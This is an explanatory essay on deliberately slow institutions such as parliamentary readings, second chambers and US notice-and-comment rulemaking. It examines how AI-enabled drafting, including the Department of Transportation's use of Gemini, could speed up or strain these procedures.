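# Deliberately slow institutions as models for pacing AI-enabled decisions

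## What a deliberately slow institution is

A deliberately slow institution is a public body or procedure whose rules intentionally delay a proposal from taking legal effect. Parliaments read a bill several times before passing it, and a second chamber must agree to what the first has approved. Regulators publish drafts and wait for objections, and some constitutions cannot be changed until after an election or referendum. The designers of these procedures assumed that everyone involved would work at roughly the same speed. Artificial intelligence makes that assumption doubtful because it lets some people draft and act much faster than the bodies that check them.

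In the United States, for example, a federal agency normally needs a year or more to issue a binding rule. Officials generally have to write a new regulation even to cancel an old one, which typically takes a year, according to Government Executive (2025). *Federal Rulemaking* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, traced 16 rules and found that they took about four years on average, with a range from about one year to nearly fourteen. GAO warned that its sample did not represent all agencies. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, found a median of 13 months, and its figures for single agencies range from just over a year at the one that administers Medicare to about a decade at the one that regulates workplace safety.

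Four of GAO's 16 rules came from the Department of Transportation (DOT). Early in 2026 the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, told colleagues that Gemini, Google's AI model, should take no more than 20 minutes to produce a draft rule, according to meeting notes reviewed by the news organisation ProPublica. Zerzan wanted rules to go from idea to complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days.

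GAO's four years run from the start of work to the final rule, while Zerzan's 20 minutes cover only a first draft, and even his 30 days end before the public has seen anything. The draft may also be of little use. At a demonstration for DOT staff in December 2025, Gemini produced something that looked like a proposed rule, but one staffer recalled that the regulatory text seemed to be missing. Still, Zerzan's claim is useful because it raises the question of which parts of those four years a machine could remove.

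### Design and backlog

An institution is deliberately slow when its rules are written to make it slow. A court with too few judges and a passport office in July are also slow, but not by design. *Two Slowness-es of Democracy* (The Brooklyn Rail, 2017) separates slowness that is a feature of democracy's design from slowness that is a symptom of its malfunction. It traces the first kind to the boule, the deliberative council of ancient Athens, and to Aristotle's view that deliberation is slow by nature, so that anyone who deliberates in a hurry is guessing. The essay distinguishes the two largely by noise, associating quiet with measured deliberation, and yelling and uncompromising stands with dysfunction. This seems a poor test, because a US senator who holds up a vote by talking all night is loud, yet the Senate's rules allow it.

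A more workable test is whether the delay would remain if the institution had all the staff it wanted. Extra clerks would clear the passport queue, but they would not change a rule that a bill's readings must fall on different days, or make an unwilling second chamber consent. Required analysis is a harder case because more staff would finish it sooner. It still differs from a backlog, because a lawmaker has demanded the work and somebody is doing it, whereas a file in a backlog is only waiting.

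Outsiders can seldom tell from the records how much of the time spent on a real decision was required work and how much was idle. GAO found that agencies kept little data on the time and staff they spent, so nobody can say how much of the four years was either. Officials did tell GAO that two long-standing statutes, one on paperwork and one on the effects of rules on small entities, required more effort from them than anything the White House had added since 2003. Some delay is neither required work nor idle time. According to Cato, the workplace safety agency expects industry to fight nearly every rule it writes and chooses to go slowly for that reason.

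### Three sources of delay

Delay that an institution builds in on purpose comes from a fixed wait, from work time or from agreement time.

A **fixed wait** is a period that must pass whatever anyone does. A tenant who must give a month's notice, for example, cannot shorten the month by packing faster. In US law, a major rule, meaning one likely to have large economic effects, cannot take effect for 60 days, which gives Congress time to review it. GAO has repeatedly found agencies setting the effective date too early. Health officials told its auditors that for some rules they counted the 60 days from when the government's official journal displayed a version, although the law counts from official publication. Long rules can take weeks to go from display to publication, and Congress lost that time.

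**Work time** is the time a procedure takes because people must draft, read, analyse or reply. It depends on who does the work and with what tools, as when an accountant goes through a shoebox of receipts. According to an article in the Yale Journal on Regulation, federal agencies receive so many public comments on their proposals that they frequently hire contractors to read and summarise them, and an AI model could probably do the same in far less time.

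**Agreement time** is the time a procedure takes because several actors must consent and do not yet agree. Three siblings who inherit a house and must all sign to sell it may take years, even if the paperwork takes only an afternoon. Something similar happens when an agency sends a significant draft rule to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs, the White House office that reviews such drafts. The office reviewed 12 of GAO's 16 rules, and 10 of them changed as a result. In five, the text of the regulation itself changed. For instance, the final rule on dietary supplements required firms to keep reserve samples for two years instead of the three in the draft.

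Most real procedures combine fixed waiting periods, work time and the need for agreement. An agency holds its proposal open for comment until a set date, then reads the comments, then has to satisfy the White House. The distinction matters because AI affects each source of delay differently. It can do much of the reading and drafting, but it doesn't shorten a fixed waiting period. Its effect on agreement is harder to predict, since software can propose compromises but can also help one side hold out, and the parties still have to want a deal. If a procedure has been slow for decades mostly because of work time, it will speed up even if its rules stay the same.

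### Why procedure binds anyone

An agency can physically print a rule that it never put out for comment, but the rule will lack legal validity. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs how US agencies make rules, requires courts to set aside any rule made "without observance of procedure required by law".

The full Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied that clause in *Airlines for America v. United States Department of Transportation* (2026). In April 2024 the department had issued a rule on the disclosure of airline fees. It had justified the rule's costs and benefits with a study that the public never had a chance to comment on, and it conceded in court that this broke the Act. Because the whole cost-benefit case relied on the study, the judges struck down the entire rule, 21 months after it was published, without deciding the other objections. The case illustrates the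 principle clearly but is a weak test of its strength, because the department was by then under a new president, had agreed to the rule being struck down and was planning to redesign or rescind it.

Courts can also suspend a rule that the government wants to keep. In September 2025 the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the part of DOT that oversees trucking, restricted commercial driving licences for people not domiciled in the United States. It used an interim final rule, which takes effect before the public comments on it. The D.C. Circuit (2025), another federal appeals court, suspended the rule in November. The judges thought the agency had probably lacked a good enough reason to skip the comment stage, since it had admitted that it lacked sufficient evidence linking a driver's country of domicile to safety. Thomas (2025), an official at the agency, then wrote in an email,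 *Restoring Integrity to the Issuance of Non-Domiciled Commercial Driver's Licenses (CDLs)*, that states could issue these licences under the old regulations until further notice.

That email shows how validity works in practice. The judges commanded no police, but once they ruled, the agency's own staff relayed the ruling and licensing offices across the country could go back to the earlier rules. A bank has a similar reason for caution, since it may have to replace money it released on an authorisation that a court later annuls. An order is of little use to the person who gave it if clerks, courts and lenders will not act on it, so that person has a motive to follow the slow procedure.

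An agency that acts quickly on a subject that frightens judges can, in effect, keep an invalid rule for a while. The Transportation Security Administration skipped notice and comment when it ordered the largest US airports to screen aviation workers entering secured areas. The D.C. Circuit (2025) agreed with the airports' side that this was unlawful, but it withheld its judgment until the agency adopted a new rule or decided that it needed none, because a gap might create security risks.

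The larger limit is that if procedure binds people by making their acts legally invalid when they skip it, it binds only those who need legal validity. A minister who wants to levy a tax needs it, because taxpayers and courts will ask for the statute. A company releasing a product that needs no licence does not, and neither does a campaigner who floods a debate with messages or a thief. Officials need it for some acts but not others. In January 2026 the Pentagon ordered its staff to deploy the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release, according to Enow's *The 30-Day problem*, a student essay from Oxford's school of government. Enow stresses that the models still operate within existing law and under congressional oversight. But an instruction to staff about which tools to use does not have to go out for public comment first.

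### How the devices came about

Parliamentary readings probably date from the late medieval period, and English practice had settled on three of them by the time Elizabeth I's reign began in 1558. Members had no copies of a bill, so somebody had to read it out to them (Parliament of New South Wales, *First reading*). The *Journal of the House of Commons* (British History Online) records that in April 1571 the Commons gave a bill on church attendance its first reading "according to the usual Course". The clerk usually read out the full text only at the first reading.

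The early readings were therefore work time, and the usual procedure did not guarantee a pause between them. An early printed book on Parliament, reproduced by the Linguistic DNA project, mentions a bill that had all three readings in one morning. Later rules required a pause. The House of Commons of Canada's *The Legislative Process* lists a rule requiring three readings on different days among those in force at Confederation in 1867 and still in force now. By then members could read a printed bill for themselves, so the readings no longer served their original purpose, and legislators kept them for the delay.

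The best-known argument for a second chamber was published in 1788 in numbers 62 and 63 of the *Federalist*, a series of newspaper essays urging Americans to ratify their new constitution. Historians usually credit these two to James Madison. Number 62 argues that a bad scheme is harder to pass when two distinct bodies must agree to it, and that a single large assembly is prone to sudden passions and to changing the laws too often. Number 63 adds that the public may occasionally demand, under a temporary delusion, measures it will soon regret, and that a steadier body can hold out until the public thinks better of them. This is an argument for agreement time, in the hope that tempers cool while the two houses disagree.

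In a more popular version, George Washington tells Thomas Jefferson at breakfast that we pour legislation into the Senate to cool it, as one pours hot coffee into a saucer. The story is poorly attested. Popik, in *The Senate is the saucer into which we pour legislation to cool*, dates its first appearance to 1871, more than seventy years after Washington's death. Berkes (2008), in *Senatorial Saucer*, written for Jefferson's house museum at Monticello, found no evidence that the conversation took place, though no proof that it did not. She adds that Jefferson wrote to Lafayette in 1789 that good legislation needs two houses, so he is an unlikely person to have questioned the need for a Senate. *Searching for the “Senatorial Saucer” Source* (2016), on the history blog Boston 1775, traces the story to the lectures of a man named Daggett, who entered Congress long after Washington had died,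 but could not trace it further.

The US Congress passed the Administrative Procedure Act in 1946, after the New Deal had created many agencies that made binding rules. Under the Act, an agency publishes a proposed rule, takes comments, and then issues a final rule that responds to the significant ones (Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program, *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration*, 2026). Agencies may skip the comments when they find them "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest", and the Congressional Research Service (2025) reports that they frequently do. Later Congresses and presidents have required further analyses. Unlike the readings and the second chamber, this procedure slows decisions mostly through the work it requires, so it is the most exposed to machines that can do that work quickly.

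### Fast actors

A fast actor is a person or organisation that uses AI to plan, draft or act many times faster than the institutions that check it. Governments, companies and campaigners can all be fast actors. A leaked presentation from the US Department of Government Efficiency, Elon Musk's cost-cutting office, proposed using AI to eliminate half of all federal regulations, in part by having it draft the documents. Campaigners may now write in an afternoon what used to take a membership drive. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, are a slightly less clear case, because the person who started one may not be watching it. An official at the US Department of Transportation predicted at a conference in January 2026 that humans would end up merely monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions".

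Most of the available figures for how much time AI saves come from enthusiasts. In July 2026 DOT's deputy secretary, Steven Bradbury, said that AI had cut the department's software development from roughly 18 months to 18 weeks (Smith, 2026, *DOT Cuts Software Timelines From 18 Months to 18 Weeks Using AI*). This speedup of a little over fourfold is the department's own figure and concerns software. It is far smaller than the ratio between 20 minutes and four years, but it may be a better guide to how much a whole process speeds up when only some of its steps get faster. Bradbury added that AI was helping staff digest the tens of thousands of comments that complex rules attract, so the department is speeding up both its drafting and its review of comments.

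The department is doing so with fewer people to catch mistakes. Federal data cited by ProPublica show that the department of about 57,000 people shrank by almost 4,000 between January 2025 and early 2026, with more than 100 attorneys among those lost. The Society of Environmental Journalists' news summary *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports warnings from former federal officials that courts may overturn actions in which agencies relied on AI. If they are right, courts would invalidate some hasty actions after agencies had taken them.

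Agencies were looking for ways around delay before they had AI. The Fifth Circuit (2026) described one attempt in an August ruling. The Department of Energy had proposed efficiency requirements that would in effect have banned gas stoves, but gave up after many hostile comments from industry. It then turned to a direct final rule, which skips the proposal stage and takes effect on a set date unless significant adverse comments arrive. The judges thought the department wanted a binding rule in place before comments could stop it. An agency with AI could prepare such a manoeuvre much faster, and could prepare several at once. Whether such actors can get around waits, readings, second chambers and similar devices depends on the kind of delay each device involves and on how badly the actor needs its act to be valid.

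## What waiting does for a decision, and what it costs

A delay is worth defending against fast actors only if it improves decisions or protects people from bad ones. Legal scholars study such delays as timing rules, which restrict when lawmakers and regulators may act or when their acts take effect. In *Timing Rules and Legal Institutions*, Gersen and Posner (2007) observed that these rules are everywhere but that legal writers had paid them little attention, although the timing of a law can matter as much as its content. A pension increase that starts next year benefits different people from one that starts in twenty years, even if the terms are otherwise identical.

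Gersen and Posner think timing rules can reduce agency problems, which arise when one person decides on behalf of another whose interests differ. They think these rules can also correct "deliberative pathologies", the ways in which a group's reasoning goes wrong. Some timing rules set deadlines instead of delays. Congress very often sets a date by which an agency must start or finish a piece of work, and *Deadlines in Administrative Law* (2008) treats these dates as a way of controlling agencies.

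### Lawmakers with something to gain

A legislature that sets its own pay is a clear example of an agency problem. Under the Twenty-Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution, which Congress proposed in 1789 and the states finished ratifying in 1992, a change in members' pay cannot take effect until after the next House election. A House member who votes for a pay rise must therefore win re-election to collect it, and one who expects to lose would be raising a successor's pay. The amendment is a weaker check on members with safe seats and on senators, only about a third of whom stand at any one election. The required wait comes after the vote, so the vote itself can still be quick.

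Herz-Roiphe and Grewal (2015), in *Make Me Democratic, But Not Yet*, applied the same idea to the constitution as a whole by proposing "sunrise amendments", which take effect only after a long delay. They argued that the delay leads legislators to act disinterestedly. Few politicians can predict which party the Electoral College, the body that formally elects the president, will favour in thirty years, so they have less reason to judge a reform of it by party advantage. The delay has to be long enough that legislators can't predict who will benefit, but a delay that long also binds people who had no vote on the rule. Herz-Roiphe and Grewal acknowledge that all constitutional lawmaking has this problem and that sunrise lawmaking makes it worse.

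Postponing a reform's start can also speed up agreement, since lawmakers who reject a painful reform today may accept one that begins later. Replying to Herz-Roiphe and Grewal, Fagan (2016) suggested in *Political Paralysis and Timing Rules* that the start depend on an event instead of a date. He calls this a stabilization rule. His example is a carbon tax that begins only if average temperature rises 1.2 degrees above its pre-industrial level. Climate scientists and sceptics could both vote for it without settling their dispute, because the sceptics expect never to pay. But the threshold may be crossed too late for the tax to do much good.

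### What has to happen during the wait

Waiting before a decision is supposed to help in several ways, each of which requires someone to act or something to change before the wait ends.

A delay lets passions subside only if it lasts long enough and the provocation stops. Three days after a terrorist attack, the funerals are still on television, and a legislator who promised a crackdown on the first evening can't easily back down. If campaigners send out new inflammatory messages every morning, which AI makes easy, people may be angrier at the end of the wait than at the start.

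Waiting brings useful new information only if someone is producing it and the decision-maker is willing to change course. Allensworth's *Delay and Its Benefits for Judicial Rulemaking Under Scientific Uncertainty* describes the US Supreme Court refusing to change a legal rule in response to a new scientific argument, then later changing it because of the same argument. Allensworth thinks the Court uses this delay to make better decisions. The delay can help because scientists keep testing the claim in the meantime, without requiring anything from the judges.

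Some information, however, cannot be gained by waiting. A city would learn more about how drivers respond to a bridge toll by charging it for a month than by discussing it for another year. Fagan and Khan, in *Optimal Legal Moments and Stabilization Rules*, note that nearly all the research on timing rules treats the public's response to a new rule as the source of information for the next round of lawmaking. For that reason, much of this research favours temporary or phased rules over a long pause followed by a permanent rule.

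People affected by a plan learn of it only if officials announce it in a way they will notice and describe plainly what it does. On the afternoon of Friday 22 December 2006, the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, released a "technical perfecting amendment" that let companies report lower total pay for their top executives. Probably few shareholders were watching for it that afternoon, and the label would not have alarmed those who were. Officials also have to give people time to prepare. In Fagan and Khan's example of a planned sea wall, residents stay and repair their houses if the government announces a date that is near enough, and this makes the wall more valuable.

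Opponents need the same notice, as well as money, staff and a body with the power to stop or change the plan. The Regulatory Review's *How Long is Too Long for Legislative Delegation?* (2020) describes the argument of Matt McCubbins, Roger Noll and Barry Weingast that delay is built into US rulemaking on purpose, partly because legislators asked for it. The delay gives members of Congress who have handed a subject to an agency time to hear from angry constituents and press the agency before the rule is final.

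Agencies can also use timing to their advantage. Potter, a political scientist at the University of Virginia, argues that agencies time their rules strategically because the president, Congress and the courts can each undo rules that took great effort to write. An agency that fears an unfriendly court or Congress has a motive to delay a rule, or to finish it before opponents gain control. So a waiting period protects less when the proposer controls its length than when the law fixes it.

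Finally, lawmakers can compare a proposal with something other than the status quo only if somebody drafts an alternative and the rules allow a vote on it. They also need time. In a 2025 opinion piece on The Volokh Conspiracy, a US legal blog, the writer argues that campaign-finance laws push members of Congress into fundraising, which leaves them less time to develop expertise and work with colleagues. If this is right, members may use an extra week before a vote to raise money.

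The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, has asked Congress to lengthen its waiting period for spending and other bills to five days to allow adequate time for review and debate. AI weakens the argument that people need this time to read and draft, but waiting also lets tempers cool and lets strangers find one another and agree what to oppose, and AI does much less to speed those up. A legislature that shortened its waits because reading had become faster would lose those benefits too.

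### The option value of waiting

When an act is hard to undo, waiting keeps open the option to act later with better information, and a simple comparison of costs and benefits leaves out the value of that option. The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, showed this in 1974, and Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed it for business investment in their 1994 book *Investment under Uncertainty*. Baird and Morrison (1999), in *Optimal Timing and Legal Decisionmaking*, applied the idea to bankruptcy. They found that merely comparing what a firm's assets would fetch with what the firm is expected to earn leads to liquidation too soon, because a firm that runs for another month can still be broken up, but one sold for parts can't be reassembled. They thought the same framework could illuminate agency rulemaking.

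Suppose a minister is deciding whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. The project has a 0.6 chance of turning out well, for a gain of 100 in some unit of value, and a 0.4 chance of turning out badly, for a loss of 120. Building now is worth 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 120 = 12 on average, so a minister who considers only this average will build.

The minister can instead commission a study, which costs 10, including the benefits lost during the wait, and gives the correct answer with probability *q*. The minister then builds only if the report is favourable. The probability that the project is good and the report is favourable is 0.6*q*, and building then gains 100. The probability that the project is bad and the report is mistakenly favourable is 0.4(1 − *q*), and building then loses 120. If the report is unfavourable, the valley stays as it is and the minister gains and loses nothing further.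 The expected payoff is therefore 60*q* − 48(1 − *q*), or 108*q* − 48, before subtracting the cost of the study, and 108*q* − 58 after.

This exceeds 12 once *q* is above about 0.65. If the study is no more accurate than a coin toss and the minister obeys it, the average result is −4. The minister would do better to ignore it and build anyway, which leaves 2 of the original 12.

If engineers could drain the valley cheaply, a bad result would mean a loss of 20 instead of 120. Building at once would then be worth 60 − 8 = 52. Waiting for a study that is right 80 per cent of the time, and acting on its result, would be worth only 36.4.

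| Cost of a bad result | Accuracy of the study (*q*) | Build now | Wait and follow the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 0.60 | 12 | 6.8 |
| 120 | 0.65 | 12 | 12.2 |
| 120 | 0.80 | 12 | 28.4 |
| 120 | 1.00 | 12 | 50 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 52 | 36.4 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 52 | 50 |

If the exit is cheap, even a perfect study isn't worth the wait. A minister with the 80 per cent study should build even after an unfavourable report, since the chance of success is still about 27 per cent and a failure costs little. That raises the value of waiting to 42, which is still less than the 52 from building immediately. Irreversibility alone does not justify a delay, because the minister also has to learn something accurate enough to change the decision.

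*Optimal Timing of Legal Intervention* (Luppi and Parisi, 2009), a reply to Gersen and Posner, considers when lawmakers should act. In an earlier model by Parisi and colleagues, summarised by Fagan and Khan, lawmakers delay a rule to the extent that they cannot recover the expense of making it, the legal environment is becoming more certain, the rule's value is growing, and its immediate benefits are small. A ban on a fraud that is emptying people's accounts today fails at least the last condition, because its immediate benefits would be large.

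Companies can also deliberately raise the cost of reversing what they do. Bocconi's *When to Step in*, a university summary of research by the economists Marco Ottaviani and Abraham Wickelgren, gives the example of integrating two platforms after a merger. The economists see this as a reason to require approval beforehand. They accept that the threat of later reversal leads companies to align their plans more closely with the public interest, but it also deters some from worthwhile projects. Where regulators can learn from results and undo mistakes cheaply, they may do better to intervene afterwards. An actor who can sign contracts and move customers in a few days could turn a mistake that costs 20 into one that costs 120 before any review begins.

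### What delay costs

In the reservoir example, waiting cost 10. With a study that is right 80 per cent of the time, waiting is worthwhile only if it costs less than 26.4, and many real delays cost more. A patient who dies before a regulator approves a treatment does not benefit from a better decision.

Fagan and Khan model this danger as a crisis that may arrive at any time and becomes more likely as time passes. Lawmakers can pay for a preventive rule that makes the crisis less severe if it comes. By waiting, they postpone the expense and learn more about what is needed, but the crisis may come first. A later rule also leads citizens to spend less on their own precautions, because those help only if the rule arrives before the crisis. The best date for the rule is therefore earlier than it would be if citizens' precautions did not depend on its timing. Fagan and Khan assume that lawmakers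 and citizens want the same thing, so their argument for speed leaves out self-interested legislators, who were one of Gersen and Posner's reasons for restraint.

Delay also favours the status quo, because a wait applies to proposals for change and seldom to existing arrangements. This didn't show in the reservoir example because the untouched valley was given a value of zero. If the towns downstream are running out of water, leaving the valley alone does harm every year, and some of it may be permanent. In that case, the option argument supports building. Opponents of a change can also delay it on purpose, as when US senators draw out the steps before a cloture vote.

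Haste sometimes helps a divided legislature to act at all. In *Legislating crisis*, Kamin (2017) argues that Congress can coordinate its negotiations better, and then enforce the deal, when it writes a looming crisis into law, such as a deadline with painful consequences, and concludes that such a threat may in some cases be better than none.

It is harder to say whether waiting favours organised interests, because both speed and delay can help them. A trade association pays somebody to read the government's official journal every morning, and a commuter doesn't, so the association gets more out of a 60-day wait. Yet Heritage complains that hurried votes on huge spending bills create more opportunities for pork-barrel spending, in which legislators steer money to projects in their own districts. Both claims are plausible, since people who helped write the text gain from a rushed vote, while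 those with the money to keep fighting gain from a long public wait. If AI made monitoring the journal nearly free, commuters' groups could watch it too, though they would still need somebody with influence to take up their complaint.

### Whether hurried laws turn out worse

If waiting improves laws, we would expect legislatures to amend or repeal hurried laws more often. The theoretical work on timing doesn't settle whether they do, because it is based on incentives, and a few famous cases are not enough to estimate a rate. Fagan and Khan cite two empirical studies, from 2015 and 2017, as evidence that lawmakers use timing rules to get better results, but evidence about how lawmakers use these rules doesn't show how fast laws fare compared with slow ones.

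In a *University of Chicago Law Review* article on emergency lawmaking, the legal scholar Vermeule questioned the common criticism that speed favours the executive and that frightened legislators hand over too much power. He accepts that this can happen but thinks the same circumstances can also lead legislators to delegate too little, with no systematic effect overall. His three episodes show that a hurried law need not err in the direction critics expect, but they are too few to establish how often hurried laws err.

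A count of later amendments would be easy to misread. Legislatures hurry in emergencies, when the facts are unclear and change quickly, so an emergency law might need more amendments than an ordinary one even if its drafters had taken a year. Other laws pass quickly because nobody objects to them, and these may last for decades. An amendment may also update a law rather than correct it. Fagan (2017), in *Legal cycles and stabilization rules*, observes that lawmakers have usually responded to predictable fluctuations by repealing, amending and enacting laws piecemeal. A tax that legislators raise in booms and cut in recessions would look like a failure in such a count, however carefully they had written it.

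The rush to issue rules at the end of a US president's term might offer a better comparison, because the deadline speeds up rules whatever their subject. Economists have looked for that rush in the monthly page count of the *Federal Register*, the government's official journal, from 1948 to 2007. But page counts only measure how much agencies published. A researcher would still have to follow each rule for years to learn whether a court struck it down or a later administration had to fix it.

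## Two chambers and other actors who must agree

A second legislative chamber can guard against hurried laws. Roughly 40 per cent of national legislatures have one, and in the strongest version, which the United States uses, neither chamber can make a law alone. The second chamber needs some time to read bills from the first, but most of the delay is agreement time, which lasts as long as the two disagree.

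### How a bill gets through both chambers

Suppose the US House of Representatives passes a bill that charges companies 50 dollars for a licence to deliver parcels by drone. The Senate can pass the bill unchanged, amend it, vote it down or never take it up. If senators raise the fee to 60 dollars, the bill returns to the House, which can accept 60, insist on 50 or propose 55. The bill can go back and forth until both chambers approve the same text, a process British politicians call ping-pong. The House and Senate can instead send members to a conference committee, which writes one compromise for both chambers to approve or reject without changes. The president then signs the bill or vetoes it, and Congress needs two-thirds of each chamber to override a veto.

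Requiring both chambers to approve a bill sets no minimum time. If both want a 60-dollar fee, they can agree to it in a day. If they disagree, negotiations can continue until the two-year Congress ends and the bill dies. An AI model could give a conference committee fifty compromise drafts in a morning, but this would help only if the members were stuck on the wording.

### What can change when several actors must agree

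In his 1995 article *Decision Making in Political Systems*, the political scientist George Tsebelis used the term veto player for an actor whose agreement is necessary to change the status quo. Institutional veto players can be individuals, such as a president, or groups that decide by majority, such as a chamber. Tsebelis also counts partisan veto players, such as the parties in a coalition government, which can block a bill even where the constitution gives them no formal veto.

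In a simple model, lawmakers disagree only about how strictly to regulate some activity, on a scale from 0 (no rules) to 100 (a ban). Each chamber votes with its median member, who has as many colleagues favoring stricter rules as looser ones and prefers whichever option is closer to his or her own position. The median is 40 in the first chamber and 60 in the second.

If the current law is at 50, it cannot change. The first chamber refuses anything stricter, because that would move the law away from 40, and the second refuses anything laxer, because that would move it away from 60. If the current law is at 20, the first chamber accepts any law up to 60, which is as far from 40 as 20 is (counting a tie as consent). The second chamber would accept anything up to 100, so the two can agree on any law from 20 to 60. The same reasoning applied to other starting points shows that only laws from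 40 to 60 are stable.

If an election then moves the second chamber's median to 45, the stable zone shrinks from 20 points to 5. The law at 50, which nobody could change before, can now move to anywhere between 40 and 50.

| Chamber medians | Current law | New laws that both chambers accept |
|---|---|---|
| 40 and 60 | 20 | up to 60 |
| 40 and 60 | 50 | none |
| 40 and 60 | 70 | down to 50 |
| 40 and 45 | 20 | up to 60 |
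| 40 and 45 | 43 | none |
| 40 and 45 | 50 | down to 40 |

Adding another veto player doesn't always make change harder. If the two chambers sit at 40 and 60, a president at 50 would block nothing that both had approved, whereas a president at 80 would widen the range of policies that can't be changed from 20 points to 40. Requiring more signatures therefore does little to slow fast actors if the new signatories think like the old ones.

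The example shows which laws can change but not how long a change takes. Both chambers know each other's position, so a law at 20 would move on the first day. Real negotiators have to guess, and Woon and Anderson (2012), in *Political Bargaining and the Timing of Congressional Appropriations*, explain delay by that uncertainty. Suppose the chamber at 60 makes the offer and knows only that the other median is equally likely to be anywhere between 30 and 50. An offer of 40 is sure to pass and brings the law 20 points closer to 60. An offer of 60 would bring it 40 points closer but passes only half the time, so its average gain is also 20. An offer of 50 would bring it 30 points closer and passes three times out of four, for an average gain of 22.5, so the best of the three offers has a one-in-four chance of refusal.

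If the chamber can make a second offer, a refusal may only delay a deal. The other side may also turn down an acceptable offer, hoping for a better one. Woon and Anderson predict that delays will grow as the two sides' positions move further apart, and they tested this on US spending bills for the fiscal years 1977 to 2009. These bills suit the test because agencies lose their authority to spend unless Congress passes something, so negotiators can't walk away. Delays were longer when the House and Senate majority parties were further apart, when the president was further from the majority parties, and when a majority party was further from its own chamber's spending committee.

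AI might shorten this kind of delay by helping each side estimate what the other would accept, though either side could also use it to bluff. It would not help with the law stuck at 50, because each chamber already knows what the other wants and refuses it.

### The case for two majorities

Defenders of a second chamber have to explain why a majority in one chamber shouldn't be enough. Koenig (2001) describes one answer from 1992, when the legal scholar Saul Levmore called the second chamber a "stopping mechanism" against some kinds of government intervention that only a simple majority supports.

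Requiring a majority in each of two chambers can have a similar effect to requiring a supermajority in one. Suppose each chamber has 101 members. If every member votes by tossing a fair coin, one chamber passes half of all bills and the two together pass a quarter. If every member has a 60 per cent chance of voting yes, one chamber passes about 98 per cent and the two together about 96 per cent. The second vote mostly stops bills with narrow support. This effect depends on the chambers deciding separately, because the second vote only repeats the first when the same party leaders direct the votes in both.

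The political scientist William Riker worried instead that a majority may have no settled preference. Suppose a third of the members rank a road above a railway and a railway above building nothing. Another third prefer the railway, then nothing, then the road, and the rest prefer nothing, then the road, then the railway. A majority then prefers the railway to nothing, the road to the railway, and nothing to the road. A single chamber could keep replacing one choice with another indefinitely, and the result would depend on when it stopped. Riker argued that a second chamber slows decisions in such cases but still lets both chambers promptly adopt a proposal that avoids the problem. If he is right, a second chamber delays decisions mainly when delay is useful.

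Both arguments depend on the status quo being safe while lawmakers wait, which is doubtful when someone outside the legislature is changing conditions. A company can release a product that no law covers without either chamber's consent, but lawmakers need both chambers to restrict it, so the second chamber gives the company more time.

### When the second chamber can only delay

Britain's House of Lords lost its veto over most bills in 1911, two years after it blocked a budget that the elected House of Commons wanted. The reasoning, according to the Institute for Government, a London think tank, is that the Lords may ask the Commons to think again, but the elected chamber should ultimately get its way.

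The Office of the Parliamentary Counsel's *Section 2 of the Parliament Act 1911* (2019), a guide for the lawyers who draft government bills, sets out when a bill can become law without the Lords' consent. The Commons must pass the same bill in two successive sessions and send it to the Lords at least a month before each session ends, and the Lords must reject it both times. At least a year must pass between the bill's second reading in the Commons in the first session, when MPs vote on its principle, and the day the Commons passes it in the second. The 1911 Act originally required three sessions and two years. The *Parliament Act 1949* reduced both, and the Commons used the 1911 procedure to pass that Act over the Lords' objections.

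Parliament has passed only seven Acts in this way, including the ban on hunting with dogs in 2004. The threat of the procedure probably matters more often than its use. The UK Parliament website lists three further bills that the Lords accepted after the Commons reintroduced them. It also describes the Salisbury Convention, under which the Lords do not vote down a government bill promised in the governing party's election manifesto.

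The Lords keep their full veto over any bill that would extend a parliament beyond five years, so a government with a Commons majority can't use the Act to postpone an election. A government might try to use the Act twice, first to remove this exception and then to extend the parliament. Most of the nine judges who considered the Act in 2005 thought this would not work, although they did not have to decide the point.

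The year is a fixed wait, but it affects a bill only if the Lords object, and the time they spend debating the bill counts towards it. For example, the Commons gave the recent bill to legalise assisted dying in England and Wales a second reading in 2024 and final approval in June 2025. Members of the Lords then proposed more than 1,200 amendments, and seven peers tabled or sponsored over 800 of these, according to Fox and James in *MPs to debate assisted dying again in September*, a Press Association report. The session ended in spring 2026 before the Lords had finished. Under the Act, running out of time counts as rejection, even though the peers never voted the bill down. The Salisbury Convention did not constrain them because the bill came from a backbench MP, not the government.

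By then the year had already passed. If the Commons had approved the same bill again and sent it to the Lords in time, it could have become law by the end of the new session whatever the Lords did. England and Fox (2026) point out in *The assisted dying bill*, a Hansard Society briefing, that a backbencher would have had trouble getting it that far because she could not allocate parliamentary time or table the necessary motions without the government's help.

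The problem did not arise, because the Commons rejected the reintroduced bill by 286 votes to 270 on 11 September 2026, as reported in The Straits Times' *UK lawmakers throw out Bill to legalise assisted dying*. Christianity Daily's *UK MPs Reverse Course, Reject Assisted Suicide Bill* gives the 2025 result as 314 to 291 in favour. The bill failed because votes for it fell by 44, while votes against it fell by only 5. One former supporter, Janet Daby, told the House that she had had nightmares after voting for the earlier version and could not in good conscience do it again.

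Supporters of second chambers can point to Daby as someone who used the extra time to reconsider. Campaigners for the bill saw a few unelected peers deliberately using up the time available for it. Both descriptions fit the events, but the delay may not be the main reason for the result. Britain also had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham, who abstained but wanted to improve palliative care first.

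The peers could use the 1,200 amendments to take up work time because each one may need a reply and a debate. A peer with an AI model could write as many in an evening. In a chamber that doesn't limit debate, AI can therefore help a small group slow a decision as well as help a government hurry one.

### Evidence on delay

Simple comparisons between countries do not isolate the effect of a second chamber. *Why fragmented parliaments stop passing legislation* (2026) reports that Germany passes about 90 per cent of government bills, while the US Congress enacts 3 to 7 per cent of all bills. The American figure includes bills with little chance of passing, most of which die in committee before reaching the other chamber.

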